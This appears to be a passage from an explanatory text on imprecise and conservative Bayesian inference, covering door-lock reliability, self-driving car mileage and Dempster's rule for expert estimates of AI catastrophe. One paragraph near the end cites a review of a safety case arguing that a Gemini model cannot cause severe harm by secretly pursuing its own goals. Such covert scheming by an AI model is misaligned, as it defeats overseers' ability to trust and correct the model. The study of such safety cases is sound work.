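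Walter, Augustin and Coolen (2011) point out in *On Prior-Data Conflict in Predictive Bernoulli Inferences* that the s = 1 range also follows from nonparametric predictive inference. According to *Direct Nonparametric Predictive Inference Classification Trees* (2021), that method makes no prior assumptions about the data. This further supports s = 1, but only for someone who knows nothing else about the lock. The argument for s = 2 is mainly caution. With two outcomes, its range includes the answer from the uniform prior whatever the data.

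An analyst who does have other knowledge may find both values far too small. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) studies faults that disable several backup parts at once, and finds that the model with s = 2 "learns too fast from the data in case of zero counts". Suppose experience at other plants suggests that between 1% and 5% of faults are of this kind. With s = 2, a record of 38 faults, none of them of this kind, divides both ends of the range by 20, giving 0.05% to 0.25%. But if the true share were 1%, such a record would occur about two times in three, so it gives little reason to cut the estimate that much.

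### When strong priors meet surprising data

A larger s fixes that problem but creates another. A prior based on real experience might count for as much as hundreds of runs, and new data may contradict it. Statisticians call this *prior-data conflict*. With a fixed strength, the range doesn't widen in response, although one might expect it to when two good sources of information disagree.

Walter and colleagues work with a prior set that puts the chance of success between 40% and 70%. Suppose its strength, s, is fixed at 5 and there are six trials. If three succeed, as the prior set would suggest, the range for the next trial is 45% to 59%. If all six succeed, it is 73% to 86%. The width is about 14 points in both cases because it equals s times the difference between the highest and lowest prior means, divided by n + s, where n is the number of trials. None of these quantities depends on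 the results.

A single prior has the same defect. *Bayesian Nonparametric System Reliability using Sets of Priors* (2016) compares data that confirm a prior with data in "massive conflict" with it. The updated distributions are equally spread, so the averaging has hidden the conflict.

Walley's remedy was to let the strength vary as well as the mean. Walter and Augustin's *Imprecision and prior-data conflict in generalized Bayesian inference* extended this to a much broader class of models, and *Robust Bayesian Reliability for Complex Systems under Prior-Data Conflict* (2016) applies it to the lifetimes of components. In the example with six trials, if the strength can be anything from 1 to 5, three successes still give 45% to 59%, but six successes now give 73% to 96%. The 73% comes from trusting the prior a good deal, and the 96% from mostly trusting the data. The range is narrower for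 three successes because the data agree with the prior, so it makes little difference which is trusted more.

Walter and colleagues object that the extra width appears as soon as the observed share leaves the prior range, however few the trials. Seven successes in ten would count as a conflict with a prior mean of 60%, which seems too sensitive. A single trial gives a share of either 0 or 100%, so it conflicts with almost any prior. They also object that s has two effects. A higher s gives more weight to the prior information, which should make an analyst more confident when the data agree with it, but it also makes the range wider.

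Alternatively, they calculate one range with the prior information and one without it, then report the lowest and highest values across both. Suppose the train maker's previous lock failed in 10 of 100 runs, and the new one has held in all 1,000. Counting the old runs as runs of the new lock gives a range of 10/1,101 to 11/1,101, or 0.9% to 1.0%. This range is narrow and almost certainly wrong, because at a failure rate of 0.9%, 1,000 clean runs in a row would happen about once in 10,000 attempts. The new runs alone give 0 to 0.1%, so the combined range is 0 to 1.0%. Including the old lock's record makes the conclusion more cautious but not more precise, which seems right when nobody can say how similar the two locks are.

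### When each run can be misread

So far the maker has known for certain whether the lock held. In practice, a sensor records the result. Suppose it misreads 1% of runs, in either direction, and its errors are independent. With Walley's model, the probability range for the next true outcome then stays at 0 to 1 after any number of readings without a failure, although such errors would hardly matter in ordinary statistics. Similarly, in Cattaneo's example, a small chance of misreporting reduced the lower probability from 0.7 to 0.

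Piatti, Zaffalon and Trojani proved this for the imprecise Dirichlet model in *Limits of Learning from Imperfect Observations under Prior Ignorance* (2005). Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues extended the result to every near-ignorance prior in *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2009). Even an error rate of one in a trillion has this effect.

A single reading is enough to show why. Take s = 1 and let ε be the sensor's error rate. If the sensor records that the lock held, Bayes' rule gives

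$$P(\text{next run fails}\mid\text{“held”})=\frac{t\left[\tfrac{1}{2}(1-t)+\varepsilon t\right]}{(1-\varepsilon)(1-t)+\varepsilon t}.$$

With a perfect sensor, ε is 0 and the expression reduces to t/2, which never exceeds 1/2. With any positive ε, it approaches 1 as t approaches 1:

| Prior mean t | Perfect sensor | Sensor that misreads 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 26% |
| 0.9 | 45% | 49% |
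| 0.99 | 49.5% | 74.5% |
| 0.999 | 49.95% | 95% |
| 0.9999 | 49.995% | 99.5% |

Someone with a prior mean of 0.9999 is almost sure that the lock always fails. If she sees it hold once, with no chance of error, she has to give up that opinion. If she only sees a sensor reading that indicates it held, then either the lock did hold, to which she gave a probability of 0.01%, or it failed and the sensor misread it, which has a probability of about 1%. The misreading is about 100 times as likely, so she keeps her opinion.

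More readings will eventually change her mind, because the probability that they are all wrong falls quickly. If the lock always fails, n readings of "held" have a probability of ε^n, which is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰ for 1,000 readings. But Walley's set has no most extreme member. It also contains someone who gave the lock a 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰ chance of ever holding, and she would still think it more likely that all 1,000 readings were wrong. However many fallible readings there are, some members of the set will still think the lock probably always fails. A single perfect reading of "held" would rule this out for all of them, because it has zero probability if the lock always fails.

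The lower probability of failure likewise stays at 0, even if the sensor records a thousand failures in a row, because some member of the set was so sure that the lock is perfect that she attributes them all to sensor error.

When every reading is clean, missed failures can widen the range but false alarms cannot. Piatti and colleagues show that the upper probability of an outcome can fall below 1 only after a reading that this outcome could never have produced. Suppose the sensor sometimes reports a failure when the lock held, but never misses a real one. A reading of "held" then proves that the lock held. False alarms reduce the probability of a clean record by the same factor for every failure rate, so the factor cancels out, and 1,000 clean readings give a range of 0 to 1/1,001, as they would with a perfect sensor. If the sensor instead never raises a false alarm but misses one failure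 in a million, the upper probability of failure stays at 1.

Few instruments are certain to detect every failure. If the sensor measures the force on the lock and its noise follows a normal distribution, any reading is possible whether the lock held or not, and the range stays vacuous. Treating the error rate as uncertain doesn't help. Piatti and colleagues let it vary from run to run according to any continuous distribution, and the range is still vacuous.

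### Can one predict the readings instead?

Piatti and colleagues consider three versions of the idea of predicting what the sensor will record instead of asking about the lock, and none of them works. The reason for trying this is that nobody can misread a reading.

An analyst could translate Walley's priors for the lock into priors for the readings. Because the sensor misreads 1% of runs, the chance that it records a failure must lie between 1% and 99%. After any number of readings, the range for the chance that the next one records a failure is still the full 1% to 99%.

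She could also apply Walley's formula directly to the readings, as if the rate of recorded failures could be anything from 0 to 1, and correct for the sensor's errors at the end, but this can give an impossible result. Suppose the sensor misreads 20% of runs and has recorded no failures in ten. With s = 2, the upper probability that it records a failure on the next run is 2/12, or 17%. But the sensor would record a failure in 20% of runs even if the lock never failed, so the correction gives the lock a negative probability of failing.

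The remaining option, which most people who use the model choose, is to ignore the errors and treat the readings as the truth. Piatti and colleagues think this is hard to justify but acknowledge that it has given useful results in practice, a paradox they say needs more research.

An example in the 2005 paper helps explain the paradox. An observer of a process with two outcomes misreads 20% of them, and she has recorded one outcome 12 times and the other 23 times. With s = 2, a plot of the updated probability against the prior mean seems to reach a maximum of about 0.34. The climb to 1 is visible only after magnifying the part of the plot where the prior mean is above 0.99999. People who ignore observation errors also ignore the prior opinions in that range, which probably explains why their results look sensible.

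### Keeping the prior away from the extremes

Piatti and colleagues conclude that their result is strong evidence against using near-ignorance priors in real statistical problems, because real observations are almost never perfect. The usual remedy is to exclude the priors that prevent learning. They suggest keeping every prior in the set at least a minimum distance from those that assign probability 1 to an outcome, and report that this restored learning in preliminary experiments.

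For the lock, this means putting a ceiling on the prior mean. The table shows the upper probability that the next run fails, with s = 1 and a sensor that misreads 1% of runs:

| Clean readings | Ceiling of 0.99 | Ceiling of 0.999999 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.5% | 99.995% | 100% |
| 3 | 25% | 82% | 100% |
| 10 | 9% | 9% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 100% |

Under the ceiling of 0.999999, the upper probability is 82% after three clean readings and 23% after the fourth. By then the chance that every reading is wrong is much smaller than the one-in-a-million chance that the most pessimistic member assigned to the lock holding. After ten readings, the two ceilings give nearly the same result as a perfect sensor. After 1,000, even a ceiling that differed from 1 by only 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ would do so. A similar floor under the prior mean lets the lower probability rise once the sensor has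 recorded failures.

With a ceiling below 1, the analyst no longer starts from ignorance. Her range for the first run is 0 to 0.999999, so she has claimed to know something about a lock she has never seen. Piatti and colleagues regard justifying this claim as the main problem, since the minimum distance is arbitrary and there is not yet a principle for choosing it. This matters little in practice for a long series of independent readings, because almost any ceiling leads to the same result, but it is a serious problem for a short series. After three readings, one ceiling gives 25% and the other 82%, and the analyst would need a reason for choosing between them, such as a prior built from engineering evidence.

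The independence of the errors matters even more than the ceiling. Suppose the sensor is normally perfect but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being stuck, in which case it records "held" on every run. If the lock always fails, the probability that all 1,000 readings are wrong is now 1/1,000 instead of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰. With a ceiling of 0.99, the upper probability that the next run fails is 98% after 1,000 clean readings, and further clean readings push it up towards 99%. The maker can solve this problem with one extra test, by jamming a lock on purpose and checking that the sensor records a failure. If the sensor records one, it is not stuck, and the upper probability drops to 0.1%.

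## Self-driving cars: the least favourable prior after clean miles

A thousand clean tests of the door lock could support a claim about a million further uses only if the analyst already thought the lock very reliable. Makers of self-driving cars face the same problem on a larger scale. In 2013, American traffic caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (RAND Corporation, 2016) how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they were at least as safe.

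If a car's rate of fatal accidents per mile is p, it has a probability of (1 − p)^n of driving n miles without one. If p equals the rate for human drivers, this probability falls to 5% after 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and would have to do so without a death. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a test with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Injuries are more frequent, so the probability of having none would fall to 5% after only 3.9 million miles at the human rate.

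These figures leave out anything engineers know about a car before its first mile, and so would Walley's model for the lock. For instance, the engineers may have thoroughly checked a simple backup system that brings the car to a safe stop. But they seldom know enough to justify a complete prior distribution.

### Stating one fact about the prior

Researchers at City, University of London developed *conservative Bayesian inference* for this situation, and its early uses included protection software for nuclear plants. The assessor states only a few facts about the prior, and the method finds the one that least supports the safety claim among all the priors that fit those facts.

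In the simplest case, the assessor states a confidence t that the accident rate is at most e, the engineers' goal. The claim to be tested is weaker: that the rate is at most p, where p is higher than e. Every prior that fits the stated fact has three parts:

- a weight of t on rates up to e,
- some weight b on rates between e and p,
- the remaining 1 − t − b on rates above p.

After n clean miles, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight on each rate x by (1 − x)^n and rescales. The first two parts support the claim and the third counts against it, so the least favourable prior has b = 0 and all of the remaining 1 − t above p. It puts that weight just above p, because a clean record is more likely there than at any higher rate. It puts the weight t exactly at e, where a clean record is less likely than at any lower rate. The confidence in the claim is then

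$$\frac{t(1-e)^n}{t(1-e)^n+(1-t)(1-p)^n},$$

and no prior that fits the stated fact gives a lower value.

Suppose t is 0.9, e is close to zero and p is one in 100 million. Imagine 1,000 car designs, of which 900 are almost perfect and 100 have a rate just above p. After 100 million miles each, nearly all of the 900 still have a clean record, and so do about 37 of the other 100. The confidence is therefore 900/937, or 96%. The least favourable prior puts the 100 just above p because cars that only just miss the target are much harder to detect than very dangerous ones, which 100 million miles of driving would almost certainly have exposed.

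Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied the method to the human fatality rate. They set the goal e a hundred times lower, at about one death in 9 billion miles. The mileage needed for 95% confidence then depends heavily on t:

| Starting confidence in the goal | Clean miles needed | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
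| 10% | 476 million | 22 years |
| 50% | 273 million | 12.5 years |
| 90% | 69 million | 3 years |
| 95% | none | none |

The first and third mileages come from Zhao and colleagues, and the other two follow from the same formula. The second almost equals Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, although the two studies define "95% confidence" differently. Kalra and Paddock mean that a car no safer than a human would produce such a record at most 5% of the time, while Zhao and colleagues mean the probability that the car meets the target, given its record. With t at 50%, the car starts at even odds of meeting the target, and a record about 19 times as likely under the target as under the human rate raises those odds to 19 to 1, or 95%.

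The method is therefore more demanding than the classical calculation only when the claim is close to the goal, because few records can distinguish between two nearly equal rates. With a starting confidence of 90%, this happens when p exceeds e by less than about a third.

The amount of road testing needed depends heavily on t. In the last row of the table, an assessor who starts at 95% needs none. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) suggest basing t on the proportion of similar systems that passed similar checks and later turned out to be free of safety faults. They would then lower the figure somewhat in case the data are unreliable. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet shown how to justify beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people want from these cars.

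### The lower end of a range

The set of priors that fit the stated fact is a credal set. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) defines the conservative result as the infimum of the updated probability over that set. This is the lower end of the range under the generalized Bayes rule. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) relates the method to robust Bayesian analysis, the study of how much conclusions change with the prior.

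The upper end is 100%, because the set includes priors that put all the remaining weight between e and p, where the claim is true. In the example with 1,000 designs, the probability that the car meets the target ranges from 90% to 100% before the tests and from 96% to 100% after 100 million clean miles. Reporting only the lower end loses little, since an upper end of 100% excludes nothing and a regulator cares mostly about the lower end.

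The range is much less useful when the claimed rate p is below the engineers' goal e. Some priors in the set then put no weight on rates up to p, so the lower probability starts at zero and belief inertia keeps it there. Someone who has stated only that a car probably has fewer than one fatal accident in 9 billion miles can never use clean miles to claim fewer than one in 10 billion.

The least favourable prior also depends on the question, and Zhao and colleagues warn against reusing the worst-case prior from one question to answer another. With the same 90% confidence in a rate close to zero, and after 300 million clean miles, the prior that gives the lowest confidence in the one-in-100-million target implies an expected rate of one fatal accident in 18 billion miles. But another prior in the set, which places the remaining 10% of probability on a rate of one in 290 million, gives an expected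 rate of one in 7.6 billion. An assessor who used the first prior for both questions would understate the worst expected rate by more than half.

Passengers and regulators may care more about whether there will be an accident in the next stretch of driving than about whether the accident rate is below some threshold. Salako's *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) derives the lowest probability of future operation without failure. If engineers start out 90% confident that the rate is close to zero, and the cars then drive 100 million clean miles, the upper probability of a fatal accident in the next 100 million is 2.6%. Walley's model, with s = 1, gives 50% for the same record. The difference comes entirely from the engineers' 90%, so the 2.6% is only as reliable as the evidence for that confidence.

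### After a fatal accident

Earlier versions of the method covered only clean records, since any failure of a nuclear protection system would be serious. Self-driving cars do have accidents, so Zhao and colleagues extended it to k accidents in n miles. At a rate x, such a record has probability x^k(1 − x)^(n−k), the same form as for the lock. This probability is highest when x equals the observed rate k/n and falls on either side. The least favourable prior still has two points. The weight against the claim is just above p, or at k/n if the observed rate is worse than p. The weight t is at whichever rate in its permitted range makes the record least likely. After an accident, this is usually the lowest possible rate, because a car with a rate that low would rarely have one.

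The assessor therefore has to state a lowest possible rate. Zhao and colleagues use 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, because even a car with perfect software can lose a tyre or an engine on a motorway. If there has been one fatal accident, 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.412 deaths per 100 million miles requires 1.15 billion miles with a uniform prior, and 3.9 billion with the conservative method and t = 0.9. For a claim of 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles after 43 fatal accidents, the figures are 6.4 billion and 79 billion.

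Zhao and colleagues argue that the larger figures serve public safety because ordinary priors contain unjustified optimistic assumptions. But much of the increase comes from the choice of 10⁻¹⁵ as the lowest accident rate. For the claim with one accident, a lowest rate of 10⁻¹² would reduce the miles required from 3.9 billion to 2.2 billion. With a lowest rate of zero, no number of miles could support the claim, since the least favourable prior would put all 90% on a car that cannot have an accident, and the accident would rule that out. Although the lowest rate matters more than any other number after an accident, it has no practical effect on the result for a clean record.

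The prior behind these results is also strange. Under it, if the car meets its goal at all, it must beat that goal by a factor of 100,000. Few engineers would believe this, and those who don't can rule it out by stating another fact. If they can justify putting at least half of the 90% probability on rates between 10⁻¹¹ and the goal, supporting the claim with one accident on record takes 1.8 billion miles. Adding such facts seems better than abandoning the method, though each one needs its own evidence.

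Zhao and colleagues also consider a company that has a fatal accident, finds no fault in the design and blames bad luck. If it had just reached 95% confidence in matching human drivers, after 69 million clean miles, their formula implies that it should drive about 1.5 billion more clean miles to restore that claim. In the example with 1,000 designs, a clean record over the 100 million miles would give a range of 96% to 100%, but a single fatal accident would widen it to practically 0 to 100%.

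### Miles driven by an earlier version

A maker that needs hundreds of millions of miles will change its software long before it has driven them. It may also want to use miles from one city to support a claim about another. Zhao and colleagues handle both cases with a second theorem. The assessor states a confidence φ that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, in addition to the confidence t that the old version meets the goal.

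The least favourable prior now has three points. With t = 0.9 and φ = 0.8, they are:

| Weight | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| t + φ − 1 = 0.7 | just meets the goal | just meets the goal |
| 1 − t = 0.1 | just misses the target | just misses the target |
| 1 − φ = 0.2 | has the lowest possible rate | just misses the target |

Clean miles by the old version reduce the second weight but not the third, because an excellent old version gives no evidence about a bad update. If φ is at most 1 − t, the first weight is zero, and so is the lower bound, whatever the record.

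Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million clean miles needed to support the claim that it matches human drivers. If the update is certain to be no worse (φ = 1), the new version needs no tests. With φ = 0.99, it needs 19 million clean miles of its own. With φ = 0.8, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed when it started with no record.

This does not justify ignoring the old version and starting again with t = 0.9, because that would assume 90% confidence in the new version's design, which the assessor has not claimed. The two stated facts guarantee only 70%, the first weight in the table. Starting from 70% and without the old version's record, the new version would need 194 million miles. The old version's 69 million miles therefore reduce the requirement by only about 20 million.

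More miles by the old version help only up to a point. With φ = 0.8, the new version's requirement never falls below about 160 million miles, and it eventually rises again. After billions of clean miles, the record, which Zhao and colleagues describe as "too good to be true", begins to favour the hypothesis that the old version is far better than its goal. Under the least favourable prior, the new version misses the target in that case.

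*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies a similar method to test scenarios. The assessor is 80% confident that the goal is met in the old setting and 90% confident that the new setting is no more demanding. After 200 clean scenarios in the new setting, adding 1,000 from the old one raises the conservative confidence from 84% to 90%, about as much as 120 more new scenarios would. Reusing old data is useful if they already exist, but how much they add depends on the assumed similarity of the two settings.

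### Changing software and dependent miles

The first theorem assumes that every mile has the same probability of an accident, independently of the others. Zhao and colleagues argue that a constant rate can be a reasonable first approximation even while the driving software changes, because the overall rate may stay roughly constant if a separate, unchanged safety system prevents most accidents. They concede that changing the software also alters the kinds of failure the safety system has to catch.

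Makers have much more data on *disengagements*, in which a human driver takes over from the car. These have become less frequent as the software has improved, but Zhao and colleagues give two reasons not to extend the trend into a forecast of safety. First, some takeovers are unnecessary, while some dangerous moments pass without a takeover because nobody notices them. As the cars improve, their supervisors may also pay less attention or trust them more, and so take over less often when they should. Second, a falling trend over many updates does not show that the latest update was an improvement. If that update made the car worse, the forecast will not change until something goes wrong.

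Dependence between miles can also weaken the evidence from a clean record. Suppose that accidents come in runs, so that in each block of ten miles, either every mile has an accident or none does. Then 100 million clean miles amount to 10 million independent observations. In the example with 1,000 designs, the lower bound falls from 96% to 91%, barely above its starting value. Real dependence would be less extreme, but many miles on the same road in the same weather are weaker evidence than the same number spread across a country. Zhao and colleagues left this to later work, and the two 2022 papers address it.

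### Popov's objection to treating the car as a black box

Peter Popov, also at City's Centre for Software Reliability, objects to giving a car a single accident rate. In *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)* (Popov, 2025), he points out that a safety claim can hold for one mix of driving conditions and fail for another. A car driven mostly on quiet motorways may meet a target that the same model would miss in heavy traffic. He proposes estimating the accident rate in each set of conditions from the whole fleet's data, then letting each car combine those rates according to its own mix. The maker could then warn or recall only the cars whose use made them unsafe.

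Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, goes further and argues that clean miles can be bad news. In an invented example, five cars of the same type drive 100 miles each without an accident. There are five sets of driving conditions, each with its own prior accident rate, and a further prior describes how often the cars will meet each one. Applying his priors to the 500 miles gives:

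| Conditions | Expected share of driving, before | After | Expected accidents per 1,000 miles, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 23% | 6.6 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 10% | 22% | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 40% | 25% | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 30% | 18% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 10% | 12% | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| All driving | | | 2.29 | 2.45 |

The expected rate has fallen in every set of conditions, but the overall rate has risen. The cars drove 127 of their 500 miles in the most dangerous conditions, which in Popov's model raises the expected share of future miles driven in those conditions. A model with a single rate does not distinguish between conditions, so all 500 miles lower its estimated rate.

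This is correct if the 500 miles are a sample of how people will use the cars, but not if the maker chose the routes, since deciding to test in snow does not make snow more common. If the original shares stay fixed, the overall rate falls from 2.29 to 1.95. The surprising part of the result therefore depends on how the miles were chosen, and Popov notes that test conditions may differ from those in later use. His more basic point still holds, because even with fixed shares an assessor has to know which conditions the clean miles covered.

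Popov also compares his results with conservative Bayesian inference. His prior gives a 2.83% chance that the overall rate is at most 1 in 1,000. After the 500 clean miles, the conservative method keeps this figure at 2.83%, while his own model lowers it to 2.3%, so he concludes that the method is not always conservative. For a rate of at most 2 in 1,000, he reports a larger gap, with 54% from the conservative method and 36% from his model. But to get 54%, he takes the 41% prior probability that the rate is at most 2 in 1,000 and places all of it at 1 in 1,000, which the theorem does not allow. The correct bound is 41%, which is still higher than 36%.

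The comparison does not contradict the theorem, because the method gives the lowest value over all priors for a single, constant accident rate, and Popov's model lies outside that set. The method is "conservative" only about the shape of the prior, though a reader may mistakenly take the word to mean cautious about everything. A set of priors that allowed the mix of conditions to vary would give a wider range.

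Popov's model also makes a strong assumption, that accident rates in different conditions are independent, so an assessor would learn nothing about fog from a million clean miles in rain. At the other extreme, the single-rate model counts a clean mile on an empty motorway the same as one in a snowstorm. The truth probably lies between the two, because many faults affect a car in several conditions but not all. Popov acknowledges this and suggests modelling the dependence, but leaves open how an assessor would find the numbers for it.

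## Two experts on AI catastrophe: combining evidence by Dempster's rule

Self-driving cars produce a record of miles driven, but nobody has a comparable record for catastrophes caused by AI, so estimates of that risk rest largely on expert opinion. Lohn proposes that each expert report more than a probability by dividing a total weight of 1 among certainty that there will be a catastrophe (C), certainty that there will not be one (N), and ignorance (I). He writes this as [C, N, I]. The die with three unseen faces, for instance, gives [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] for a star. The belief in a catastrophe is C, and its plausibility is C + I.

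An expert can fill in a triplet by judging how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe (C) and against one (N). Ignorance is whatever remains. Lohn converts a triplet into a probability by dividing C by C + N, which leaves ignorance out. An expert who gives a probability of 25% may therefore mean [0.25, 0.75, 0], with a lot of evidence against a catastrophe, or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], with almost no evidence either way. The plausibility of a catastrophe is 0.25 in the first case and 0.997 in the second.

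Lohn applies this to the sceptics and the concerned forecasters, whose probabilities of catastrophe, 0.001 and 0.25, differ by a factor of 250. The sceptics might hold [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Both groups would then have the same belief in a catastrophe, 0.0005, and disagree only about the evidence against one and how much they don't know.

This agreement depends heavily on how one converts triplets into probabilities. The concerned group's 25% comes from only 0.2% of the weight in its triplet. Splitting the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes would be just as simple, and would give the sceptics 25% and the concerned group 50%. Lohn presents the shared belief only as a mathematical possibility. He expects the groups' beliefs to differ because of the reasons they gave. The concerned group pointed to cases where a more intelligent species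 had wiped out a less intelligent one, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow.

### Multiplying the weights

Dempster's rule of combination is easiest to see with witnesses. In Lohn's example, Mrs. Peacock is 80% reliable and accuses Colonel Mustard of a murder. Miss Scarlett is 75% reliable and accuses Professor Plum. If a witness is unreliable, her accusation tells the jury nothing. Assuming that the reliability of one has no bearing on that of the other, there are four cases:

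| Reliable witnesses | Weight | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| both | 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 | impossible |
| only Mrs. Peacock | 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 | Mustard did it |
| only Miss Scarlett | 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 | Plum did it |
| neither | 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 | nothing |

The first case cannot be true, because only one man is the murderer. Its weight, 0.6, is the *conflict* between the witnesses. Dempster's rule drops this case and divides the other weights by their sum, 0.4. This gives a belief of 50% that Mustard is guilty and 37.5% that Plum is, and leaves 12.5% undecided.

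For two triplets, the conflict is

$$K=C_1N_2+N_1C_2,$$

and the combined weights are

$$C=\frac{C_1C_2+C_1I_2+I_1C_2}{1-K},\qquad N=\frac{N_1N_2+N_1I_2+I_1N_2}{1-K},\qquad I=\frac{I_1I_2}{1-K}.$$

Lohn takes two imaginary experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If they assign the rest of their weight to ignorance, their triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. Their evidence does not conflict, so the combined ignorance is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The belief in a catastrophe is therefore 0.32, higher than either expert's, and the plausibility is 1.

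If the rest of each expert's weight counts against a catastrophe, the triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. The conflict is 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29. The experts agree on a catastrophe with weight 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe with weight 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. Dividing 0.03 by 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 gives a belief of 0.042, and because no ignorance is left, the plausibility is also 0.042.

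The experts' estimates of 15% and 20% combine to about 4%, which is lower than either one. With no ignorance, Dempster's rule gives the same answer as Bayes' rule with a starting probability of 50%. Both estimates are below 50%, so they count as independent pieces of evidence against a catastrophe, and together they lower the probability more than either does alone. If both experts had instead started from 10% and raised it, each for a separate reason, Bayes' rule would give a combined probability of 28%. Dempster's rule doesn't take the experts' starting probability into account, and it can't be worked out from the triplets.

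*Yager's rule* uses the same products but adds the conflict to ignorance instead of rescaling. For the second pair of triplets, it gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], or a belief of 0.03 and a plausibility of 0.32. Lohn suggests this may be better when the conflict arises because neither expert knows enough.

He also considers an analyst who trusts each expert only 30%. She multiplies C and N by 0.3 and assigns the other 0.7 to ignorance, which gives [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. The choice of rule then hardly matters:

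| Meaning of the remaining 85% and 80% | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| ignorance | either | 0.32 | 1 |
| evidence against | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| evidence against | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| evidence against, from experts 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| evidence against, from experts 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

The stated 15% and 20% are the same in every row, but the belief changes by a factor of ten depending on how the analyst interprets the remainder. Asking the experts what they meant is therefore more useful than choosing carefully between the rules.

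### Counting one safety test twice

Lohn combines only experts' estimates, but the same formulas can also take in the result of a safety test. The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from his brief. The first expert's discounted triplet is [0.045, 0.255, 0.7], which gives a catastrophe a plausibility of 0.745. An AI model then passes a test that has a 50% chance of being sound. A pass proves that there will be no catastrophe if the test is sound, but is no evidence either way if it isn't, so the triplet for the pass is [0, 0.5, 0.5].

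The conflict is 0.045 × 0.5 = 0.0225. Multiplying the two plausibilities and rescaling gives

$$\frac{0.745\times0.5}{1-0.0225}\approx0.38.$$

The belief in a catastrophe falls from 0.045 to 0.023. If a second department then sends the analyst a report on the same test and she enters it as new evidence, the plausibility falls again, to 0.19. Ten copies of the report would bring it below 0.001, although she would have learned nothing since the first.

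The error is in the multiplication. If two tests each have a 0.5 chance of being unsound, independently of each other, the chance that both are unsound is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, but if one test is reported twice, the chance is still 0.5. Dempster's rule always multiplies, so it is correct only if the sources are sound or unsound independently of each other. Two experts who disagree completely can still violate this condition, because both may have relied on the same faulty article.

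Most real tests are partly dependent. Suppose the developer runs two different tests in the same artificial environment. With probability 0.4, the environment is so unrealistic that both tests are worthless. Otherwise, each has an independent 1/6 chance of being worthless. Each test is still sound with probability 0.5, but both are worthless with probability 0.4 + 0.6/36, or about 0.42. Two passes then reduce the plausibility to 0.32, compared with 0.38 for one pass and 0.19 for two passes on independent tests. The second test therefore adds little, which cannot be seen from its pass rate alone.

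Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, faced this problem when they reviewed Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. They compared how likely the test results would be if the claims were true with how likely they would be if the claims were false, but did not publish numerical scores, partly because the evidence was "overlapping and non-independent". That decision seems right. An analyst who still wants a number should merge the overlapping tests into one body of evidence before combining it with the rest.

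Yager's rule has the same fault. With it, the plausibility falls to 0.40 after one report of the pass and to 0.21 after two. Its result also depends on the order of combination. When the experts have no ignorance and there is one passed test, merging the experts and then adding the test gives a catastrophe a plausibility of 0.175, but merging the second expert with the test and then adding the first expert gives 0.235. Dempster's rule gives the same answer in either order.

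### Zadeh's two doctors

The best-known objection to Dempster's rule comes from Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy set theory. In his example, one doctor gives a patient a 99% chance of meningitis and a 1% chance of a brain tumour. A second doctor gives a 99% chance of concussion and a 1% chance of a brain tumour. The only diagnosis that both consider possible is the tumour, which gets a weight of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards the other 0.9999 as conflict and rescales what remains, which makes the tumour certain even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

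A defender of Dempster's rule can point out that Bayes' rule does no better with these numbers. The first doctor ruled out concussion completely and the second ruled out meningitis, so if both are right, only the tumour is left. The absurdity comes from the zeros, as it did for the chemical plant whose first risk model gave an incident zero probability. If each doctor moves 0.1 percentage points from their favoured diagnosis to the other doctor's, the combined probability of a tumour is 5%, and meningitis and concussion get about 48% each.

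Discounting the doctors has a similar effect. If the analyst treats each as 99% reliable and moves 1% of each doctor's weight to ignorance, the belief in a tumour drops from 100% to 1.5%. This is a good reply, because no doctor is perfectly reliable. But it means that an analyst should never enter an expert's numbers without discounting them. It also means that the result depends almost entirely on a tiny discount, whose size she would have trouble justifying to within a factor of ten.

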